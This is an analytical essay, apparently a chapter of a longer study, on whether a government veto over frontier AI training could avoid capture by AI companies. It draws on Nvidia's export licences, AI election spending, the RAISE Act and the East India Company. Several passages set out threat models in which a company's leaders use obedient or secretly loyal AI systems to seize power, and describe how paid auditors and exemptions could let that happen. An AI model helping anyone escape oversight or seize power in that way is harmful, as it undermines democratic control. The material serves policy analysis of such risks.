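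### Auditors whom the company pays

Unlike Boeing's representatives, the auditors in the White House accord will not be employees of the company they audit, but they will still depend on it for money. Anthropic has already chosen Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or the government, and that neither source of funding yet exists. An auditor in this position may report honestly and still avoid questions that could lose it the contract.

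There are still good reasons to delegate. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. Manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better than any official can. Under this system, US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. After the MAX crashes, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the process, and in January 2020 it recommended keeping delegation and improving it.

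Some of this carries over to AI. Developers understand their models better than CAISSI does, and they pay specialists far more than a government can. An agency that ran every test itself might take months to evaluate each model. Private evaluators can also move faster than a legislature, as OpenAI's four agreements show.

But the argument from size is weaker. Aviation has thousands of designs, parts and modifications to certify, whereas Khan counts about five frontier AI companies. Khan suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. If the government placed 40 inspectors in each of five companies, at $1 million a year each including computing and competitive pay, the 200 inspectors would cost $200 million a year. That is the same as the minimum average payment from Anthropic to Accenture. A levy on the five companies could cover it without letting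 any of them choose its inspectors.

Delegation also works best when the company and the regulator want the same result. Boeing's engineers did not want the MAX to crash, and the company lost billions of dollars and much of its reputation because of the aircraft. The inquiries describe commercial pressure and concealment by people who thought the software was safe enough, or hoped so. A leader planning to seize power wants the outcome the inspector is there to prevent, and under delegation he would choose the auditor, approve its staff and decide what they could see. An auditor paid by the company could find many ordinary defects that CAISSI would miss. To detect a planned seizure of power, the agency would have to choose and pay the inspectors itself and let them talk to anyone in the building.

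## Nvidia's export licences and the AI industry's political spending

Even good inspectors can't help an agency that is unwilling to refuse a permit. Nvidia, a very rich company whose chips train most leading AI models, has needed a US licence to sell its best products to China since 2022, and has worked to loosen that requirement. The rule is aimed at China's military rather than at an American chief executive, but officials still have to say no to a company with powerful friends.

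Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. George Stigler, who set out the classic version of the theory in 1971, thought this was the normal outcome. A rule may cost one company billions of dollars but have little effect on each member of the public, so the company follows the rule-making closely and almost nobody else does.

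### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to fit American export limits. By early 2025 officials were ready to restrict the H20 too. On 4 April Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida estate. Within days the White House put the restrictions on hold, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources. One of them said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

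On 15 April Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge because the government had restricted H20 sales to China after all, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government worried that the chip's fast connections would help China build supercomputers.

Officials reversed themselves in July. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China should get enough lesser chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in O'Dwyer's, *Nvidia Calls in BGR for Trade, AI Support*, 2025). He also linked the decision to trade talks in which Washington was seeking Chinese rare earth magnets.

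In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Weeks later the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, as VectorShift's *2026 q2 summary* of Nvidia's earnings call noted. On the call, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had licences but that it had not shipped anything under them. Sales under these licences eventually came to about $60 million, or 1% of the April charge, partly because Chinese regulators had discouraged their companies from buying.

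Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far better chip though not Nvidia's newest. He said this would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Trump schválil za „určitých podmínek“ vývoz některých čipů Nvidia do Číny*. Lutnick said that Huang and Trump had discussed the H200 "more than a dozen times", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Huang argued that Chinese developers would stay partly dependent on the United States if they used American chips, but would learn to compete if they used Chinese ones.

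The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 required an independent test of the chips, barred military use and limited China to half the number sold to American customers. The government's share had meanwhile risen. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Huang testified that Trump first wanted 50% and that Nvidia bargained him down to 25% (News' *Nvidia CEO faces 11 hours of closed-door questioning by lawmakers* (2026)). Meeks also says that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had warned the company that it could not legally hand over a share of its profits (The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). The administration instead charged a 25% duty, which customs officers can collect when the chips pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China.

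Nvidia then shipped very few of the chips. By May 2026 the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to CNA's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In the quarter ending on 26 July the H200 brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

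Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it was granting import licences case by case, and buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so on the same assumptions as before, 75,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 39 days. The American licence was therefore no longer much of a barrier, and a second government kept the chips out for its own reasons. A company that tried to take power in its own country would face no such second government.

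### Influence and coincidence

The gift that has drawn the most attention, Nvidia's $25 million pledge towards a new White House ballroom, is the weakest evidence of influence. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that the White House had asked for the money. Nvidia made the pledge in October 2025, two months before the H200 announcement, and asked to remain anonymous, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). The H20 licences came before the pledge, so it can't explain them unless someone had promised the money earlier, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia made the pledge in exchange for the H200 decision.

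The government's treatment of AMD is some evidence that Nvidia did not receive a private favour. It restricted AMD's equivalent chip in April 2025, took the same 15% from AMD in August and promised AMD the same approach in December. That looks like a policy change for a class of chips, although AMD may have benefited from Nvidia's lobbying.

The duty probably matters more than the ballroom gift. If an H200 sells for $25,000 and ten Chinese companies each buy their full allowance of 75,000, Nvidia would receive $18.75 billion and the government would collect about $4.7 billion, nearly 190 times the value of the gift. A government that takes a share of each approved sale has a reason to approve sales even if every official is honest. An agency that charged AI companies a percentage of the revenue from each permitted model would have the same conflict of interest.

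The best evidence of influence concerns the terms of the licences. On a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen officials who were drafting the H200 conditions that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang. "He wants this to go fast," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which reposts reporting by Semafor. The officials wanted chip sellers to vet any cloud customer buying more than a few thousand chips, while Nvidia pressed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. Kessler's bureau replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with companies, and that four departments sign off on the final version. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they describe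 pressure on particular officials over particular conditions, which is much harder to explain as coincidence than the timing of a gift.

Nvidia also approached the officials investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Teter phoned Kessler about the case in late summer 2025. In the following weeks, Kessler's staff had to send any request to Nvidia through him or get his approval, and this restriction applied to no other chipmaker, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Teter then wrote to the investigators, who declined to meet him. Kessler told them to continue and follow the rules, and there is no evidence that he ordered them to share information or change their findings (NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*).

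The department's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed looks worse. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and early November 2026, and Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, which retells reporting by Axios. Lutnick warned that acting would start a trade war with China, which was a real concern whatever he thought of Nvidia. The department denied the account's claim that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November.

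A company can keep buying until an official puts it on a blacklist, so a friendly official can help it by doing nothing. If the company needs a licence to buy, a friendly official has to sign one. That leaves a dated document that Congress can ask about later, as it did with the H200. A training veto should therefore block training until the government approves it, as licensed chips would.

### Expertise and jobs

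Capture usually works through money, expertise or jobs. Expertise gives a company influence when officials depend on the company to tell them what is technically possible. In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that chips could not report their location without entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool any such system. A former aide told Semafor that one committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. Others said the company counted on most aides not having the technical background to argue. Nvidia has since built its own location tool.

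Officials also depend on companies for basic facts. Bloomberg has reported that Nvidia sold Megaspeed about 50,000 more chips than it disclosed to the government. Journalists could check Nvidia's figure because Malaysia keeps import records. Training runs leave no customs records, so an AI agency would have even less evidence to check a developer's claims.

Nvidia's lawyers know far more about chips than most congressional aides do, and some of what they tell officials is true and useful. An agency that refused to listen would write bad rules. An agency can protect itself by employing people who can tell when a company is wrong, but the export bureau was losing such people. Many of its senior staff left in February 2025, including the government's most experienced export control expert.

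Companies can also gain influence through officials who hope to join the industry or who have come from it, but the evidence here is thin. Nvidia hired the lobbying firm BGR in August 2025, and a former aide to Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi heads the team. Anthropic retained Fierce Government Relations, a firm with strong Republican ties. Such hires help a company reach members of Congress, but they don't show that anyone at the export bureau approved a licence in the hope of a job, and Nvidia hired BGR after the government had agreed to license the H20.

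### Money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic had small lobbying budgets until recently. In federal filings, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The 2026 elections brought in much larger sums through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks of AI super PACs had opposing goals.

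| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

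These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it spent most of its money on candidates who were expected to win. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its Republican arm and a linked committee together spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

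It is hard to say how much either side's spending affected the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. His defeat is often described as the network's greatest success, but his supporters in Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The victory also hurt the network, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who sponsored state AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

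Even a winning candidate may not do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, thinks the spending was meant to frighten lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. If she is right, its main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced, which election results wouldn't show. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than donors now. Exit polls support him, since two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

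Public anger helps more in winning elections than in passing laws. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the elections. An industry that wants to prevent a training veto can therefore lose most of its races and still block the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act and the bills companies support

The law that made Bores a target, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, had already lost its strongest clause. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

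Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them from January 2027.

Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, but Hochul also wanted New York to have similar rules to California, which had just passed its transparency act. Both probably contributed to the changes, which removed the clause closest to a veto and kept the reporting duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the amended law.

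Anthropic has gone further than most of its rivals in asking for regulation. The bill it pitched to Congress in October 2026 would let a judge suspend a model and require independent evaluators to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

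The draft allows a suspension only if the danger is foreseeable and imminent, threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A corporate power grab is not on that list. A chief executive who used an obedient model to plan a campaign of deception or to place secretly loyal systems in the army would fall outside all three categories until a cyberattack took place. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left this out on purpose, and most other drafts omit it too. But a company that writes the first draft of its own regulation influences which dangers are debated.

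### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has also treated one leading AI company harshly. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon work after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified systems and accepted other lawful national security uses. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as being about who sets those limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards.

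A government captured by the AI industry would not have done this to one of the industry's richest companies. This is good evidence that AI companies don't control Washington as a group, and their rivalry in the elections also suggests this. Competitors also have a reason to object when an exemption helps only one of them.

The episode is less reassuring for a training veto, however. The government rewarded Nvidia, which asked for favours and gave the administration a share of its sales, and punished Anthropic, which refused to remove its limits. A president who treats companies this way has not been captured by the industry, but he may still approve permits for the company he finds most useful, whose leaders may have the best chance of taking power. Rival companies would not always push for a stricter veto, because all of them benefit from a high compute threshold or an exemption for internal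 use.

### An open bid for power and an early exemption

A company with Nvidia's kind of influence would probably lose it by openly trying to seize the state. Officials do favours for companies because they expect to stay in office and enjoy the results, and they could no longer expect that from a company trying to replace the government.

Events in late 2026 roughly show how quickly such support can weaken. Huang lost his job as chief executive in November after admitting an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American intelligence suspected her of working for China, but Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties attacked him. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened by saying that national security had been "jeopardized" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before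 the Senate Banking Committee*).

Trump intervened, though, and Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after his removal, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was part of the reason, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A company so important to the economy has some protection even when it embarrasses its allies. But Trump risked little by supporting Huang, since nobody accused Huang of wanting to replace him.

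The exception would be a company the state could no longer do without. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other developers were willing to replace it. If one company's models ran most of the army's logistics and cyber defence, officials might hesitate to act against it even after they understood what its leaders were doing.

A careful company would ask for what it needed years before that moment, when the request looked like ordinary business. Nvidia's request on vetting illustrates this, although Nvidia presumably wanted only to sell more chips. At the speed and efficiency assumed before, a cloud customer would need about two years and eight months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run with 3,000 chips, but only 96 days with 30,000. Raising the vetting threshold from 3,000 chips to 30,000 would let an unvetted customer train a frontier model that quickly, yet to most people it would look like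 a dull change to a licence condition.

A training veto would contain many such numbers and definitions. A company could ask the agency to leave out post-training, exempt models used only internally, or automatically approve any application that goes unanswered for 30 days. Each request would have a respectable argument behind it, and the official who granted it might be right that the company was harmless at the time. If the company's leaders later wanted to seize power, they would not need help from anyone in the agency, because the training run they needed would already be legal.

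The Senate's rules would then favour the company again, because closing an exemption written into the statute would need 60 votes, and 41 senators could keep it open. Congress could reduce this problem by making every exemption expire after two years. The company would then have to ask again, and somebody would have to defend the answer in public.

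## The East India Company: a licensed company that took over territory

The East India Company was a London trading company, founded in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Like an AI developer under a training veto, it depended on its home government's approval. Parliament granted its privileges for decades at a time, and in the middle of one of those terms the Company conquered Bengal, which it went on to rule.

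### What Parliament had approved

The Company's later powers rested on the charter of 1698, which granted an exclusive right to trade. The charter also let the Company appoint governors, set up courts and raise soldiers, according to *Government of India*, a legal history by Courtenay Ilbert. Merchants wanted these powers to protect settlements a six-month voyage from home, and the Company later used them to conquer a province.

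Ministers often needed money, and the Company paid for each extension.

| Act | Privileges extended to | What the state received or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1726 | A loan of £1.2 million without interest |
| 1730 | 1766 | £200,000, and lower interest on its existing debt to the Company |
| 1744 | 1780 | A loan of more than £1 million at 3% |
| 1781 | 1794 at the earliest | £400,000, and three-quarters of the profits left after an 8% dividend |
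| 1793 | 1814 | A promised share of surplus revenue |
| 1813 | 1834 | An end to the monopoly, except on tea and trade with China |
| 1833 | 1854 | An end to all the Company's trading |

The approval in force when the Company took Bengal dated from 1744, the year war broke out with France. The Company had hardly any army then, and began recruiting Indian troops at Madras only in about 1748. A training permit that let a company keep and use a model indefinitely would become outdated in the same way.

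### The conquest of Bengal

Bengal was the richest province of the Mughal Empire, and its ruler, the nawab, was independent in practice. In June 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daula captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, retook it with the help of a Royal Navy squadron under Vice-Admiral Watson. Clive then conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. When Clive fought the nawab at Plassey on 23 June 1757, Mir Jafar held back his troops.

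Clive made Mir Jafar the new nawab. The Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019) puts the amount Clive took from the Bengal treasury at £2.5 million for the Company and £160,000 for himself. After the Company won another battle, at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company kept a nawab in office to run the criminal courts. Ilbert thinks Clive wanted real power over the territory without formally ruling it.

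Nobody in London could have managed these events by letter. Only a year passed between the loss of Calcutta and the battle of Plassey, barely enough time for news to reach England and orders to return. Disputes with the directors were just as slow. In December 1759 Clive and four members of his council signed an angry letter to them. The directors' order dismissing the four council members was dated 21 January 1761, nearly 13 months later. By then Clive had left India, and the order still had to be shipped there.

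Distance was only part of the problem, because the government had a written warning. On 7 January 1759, Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing the war against France, that 2,000 European soldiers would be enough for the Company to take sovereignty over Bengal, which would bring in more than £2 million a year. He thought this might be too much for a trading company and suggested that the state consider taking Bengal instead.

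Pitt discussed the letter that November with John Walsh, Clive's former secretary. He thought the plan workable, but Walsh reported him as saying that the Company was not fit to have such a revenue, and that the revenue "would endanger our liberties" if the Crown had it. Pitt also mentioned that the Company's charter had about 20 years left. Walsh warned him that if the state did nothing, the Company would eventually take Bengal for its own security. Walsh left thinking that Pitt would let the Company do as it pleased. The Company gained the tax revenue less than six years later.

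An AI agency could telephone a developer, so it would not face the delay of sending orders by ship. But an official who learned that a company's model could soon give its owner great power might hesitate for Pitt's reason, because taking the model from the company would give it to the head of state.

### A share for the Treasury

The Company's shareholders responded to the grant by raising their dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767. The House of Commons appointed a committee of inquiry in November 1766, 15 months after the emperor's grant. People were already asking whether a trading company could acquire territory for itself. Parliament put off that question. Its acts of 1767 let the Company keep its territory and revenue for two years in return for paying the Exchequer £400,000 a year, and Parliament later extended the arrangement. Ilbert believes Parliament first directly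 recognised the conquests in these acts.

The government would now lose money if the Company lost Bengal, which gave it a conflict of interest. The American duty on Nvidia's chip sales to China creates a similar one.

The profits fell short of expectations. The Company was paying for an army of about 30,000 and sending around £1 million a year to the emperor, the nawab and other Indian dignitaries. Its employees, whose salaries were tiny, were also getting rich at its expense. A Commons committee found they had taken almost £6 million in gifts from Bengal's princes and other inhabitants between 1757 and 1766, not counting the grant to Clive. In 1770 a famine killed between a fifth and a third of Bengal's people, depending on the estimate. In July 1772 the directors admitted they were £1.3 million short of what they needed for the next three months.

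The prime minister, Lord North, could have let the Company fail. He told Parliament that the Crown would govern the territory better than "Directors incapable of governing it", according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, but he still rescued the Company. In 1773 Parliament suspended the Company's annual payment to the government and lent it £1.4 million, three and a half times that payment. In return the Company had to limit its dividends and show its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

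Parliament passed the Regulating Act alongside the loan, admitting at the start of the Act that the charters' powers lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses (Fordham University, *Regulating Act*). The Act banned gifts, appointed a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, and set up a royal court in Calcutta. It also required the directors to pass letters about revenue and military affairs to ministers within 14 days. This limited the delay in London, but letters still spent months at sea.

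Three of the four councillors opposed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. The act also did not settle whether the council or the court had final authority. Parliament had given the court legal power to restrain the Company's officials, but those officials commanded the troops. When the court sent a sheriff to serve a writ on a landholder, the council ordered soldiers to drive him off. Parliament sided with the council in 1781.

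### Fox's bill and the Company's members of Parliament

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with North, tried to take direct control of the Company with a bill that would have put it under seven commissioners. All seven were friends of Fox and North or firm supporters of their government, so opponents could plausibly claim that Fox wanted the Company's well-paid jobs for his party.

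Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, describes how the Company fought Fox's bill. Fourteen directors opposed it, and the shareholders were so hostile that the chairman, who supported Fox, had to resign. The Company appealed to the public, but the bill still passed the Commons comfortably. King George III let the House of Lords know that he disapproved, and the Lords rejected it. Richard Atkinson, a merchant who chaired the shareholders' committee against Fox, had helped to canvass the Lords before the vote. The king dismissed Fox's government and appointed the younger William Pitt, son of the minister Clive had written to.

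The Company's campaign helped the king, but it would probably have failed without him. The voting also gives little support to the fear, described in UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion*, that men who had grown rich in India would form an unbeatable bloc. Philips counts 58 members of Parliament with Company interests in November 1783, about a tenth of the Commons. Twelve deserted Fox over the bill, but at least half of the 58 supported it. Voters elected 60 such members in 1784, of whom 36 supported Pitt and 14 supported Fox. *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* finds that the officials who had returned from India and sat in Parliament, about 45 at their peak, never acted as one interest group.

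Many more members of the Commons owned Company stock. The historian William Dalrymple puts the figure at around 40% of the House in *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay of August 2026. Shareholders had a motive to keep the Company solvent, which may explain the rescue of 1773 better than any organised faction does.

The best evidence of influence comes from just after the reform. The nawab of Arcot, in southern India, had borrowed huge sums from Company employees at exorbitant interest, and many of the debts were suspect. Pitt's India Act of 1784 told the directors to investigate them. At least 13 members of Parliament were among the creditors or their allies, and Henry Dundas, who soon dominated the new supervisory board, had shown a draft of the act to the creditors' agent. That October, about a month after the board first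 met, Dundas and the board recognised all the debts without an investigation, overruling the directors, who wanted an inquiry into the most doubtful group.

### From Pitt's India Act to 1858

Having learned from Fox's defeat, Pitt consulted the directors while drafting his act and left them the right to appoint staff and run the trade. The act put the Company's civil and military policy under a Board of Control, whose six members came from the government or the king's Privy Council. The board could send secret orders about war and peace through a committee of three directors. Either the Crown or the directors could recall a governor. Philips calls the act clever and dishonest, because its vague wording hid from the Company how much power it was losing.

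The act also forbade wars of conquest but allowed the Company to defend itself. Philip Francis, a member of Parliament who had sat on Hastings's council, objected that a governor who wanted a war could always invent a threat. He was largely right. By 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and had conquered much of the subcontinent. An exemption for "defensive" AI research could fail in the same way if the AI company decided what counted as defensive.

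When Parliament renewed the Company's charter in 1813, it opened trade with India to competitors. It also strengthened the Board of Control and required the Crown's approval for senior appointments, according to *The Government of India*. At the next renewal, Parliament ended the Company's trade from 1834 but let it continue to govern India. The Company therefore lost the business Parliament had originally licensed but kept the power that had grown out of it. An AI law that restricted a company's sales but not its internal use of models would similarly limit its business while leaving it the power it gained from its models.

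Parliament never refused a renewal outright, and in 1853 it let the Company go on governing without a fixed end date. It transferred India to the Crown in August 1858, only after a huge uprising that began in 1857 among the Company's own Indian soldiers. The Company was gone by 1874. The British government could have ended the Company's rule decades earlier, but it would have had to be ready to collect the taxes, pay the army and run the courts, which the Company was already doing.

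### The comparison with AI companies

Dalrymple told TIME that he wrote in 2013 that the Company had no modern equivalent. In his 2026 essay, he argues that the largest technology companies are acquiring similar powers. His strongest example is Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly foiled a Ukrainian naval attack. A private owner had made a military decision, much as the Company's officials once decided whom to fight. Dalrymple concedes that today's companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory.

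Other writers are more worried about dependence than conquest. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* summarises an essay by Allison Stanger, who thinks AI companies are taking over public functions in information, infrastructure and money. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) claims that the Company ruled India through local leaders' dependence, not military conquest. That is wrong about Bengal, where the Company fought two decisive battles. But dependence mattered in Britain, where the Company's annual spending reached about a quarter of the government's, by Dalrymple's figures.

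Critics point to the Company's close ties with the state. Fair Observer's *Corporate Power From Armies and Cannons to AI* describes the chartered companies as instruments of state policy, which fought under the national flag and shared their profits with the state. The royal squadron at Calcutta and the £400,000 a year the Company paid the government support this reading, although Clive and his colleagues chose most of their wars themselves. Halari notes that modern corporations lack the Company's military strength and have better governance. An opinion article in ThePrint adds that no company yet has a monopoly on AI, whereas British law gave the Company a trade monopoly for more than a century. An AI company's rivals could report it or match its models.

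The biggest difference is that the Company used its power abroad. The people it conquered had no votes in Britain, and many Britons gained from the conquest. The US government might similarly tolerate an American company using an approved model to take control of a small foreign country, especially if the government shared in the proceeds. The Company never tried to overthrow Parliament, so its history is weak evidence about how quickly a government would act to save itself.

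Dalrymple counts 85 years between the first serious attempt to control the Company, in 1773, and the Crown's takeover. This probably overstates how long the Company was beyond the state's reach, because the Board of Control could direct its policy from 1784, 27 years after Plassey. British control ended the Company's private seizure of power but did not reverse it. Ministers did not use the board to give Bengal back, the Crown kept it after 1858, and India remained under foreign rule until 1947.
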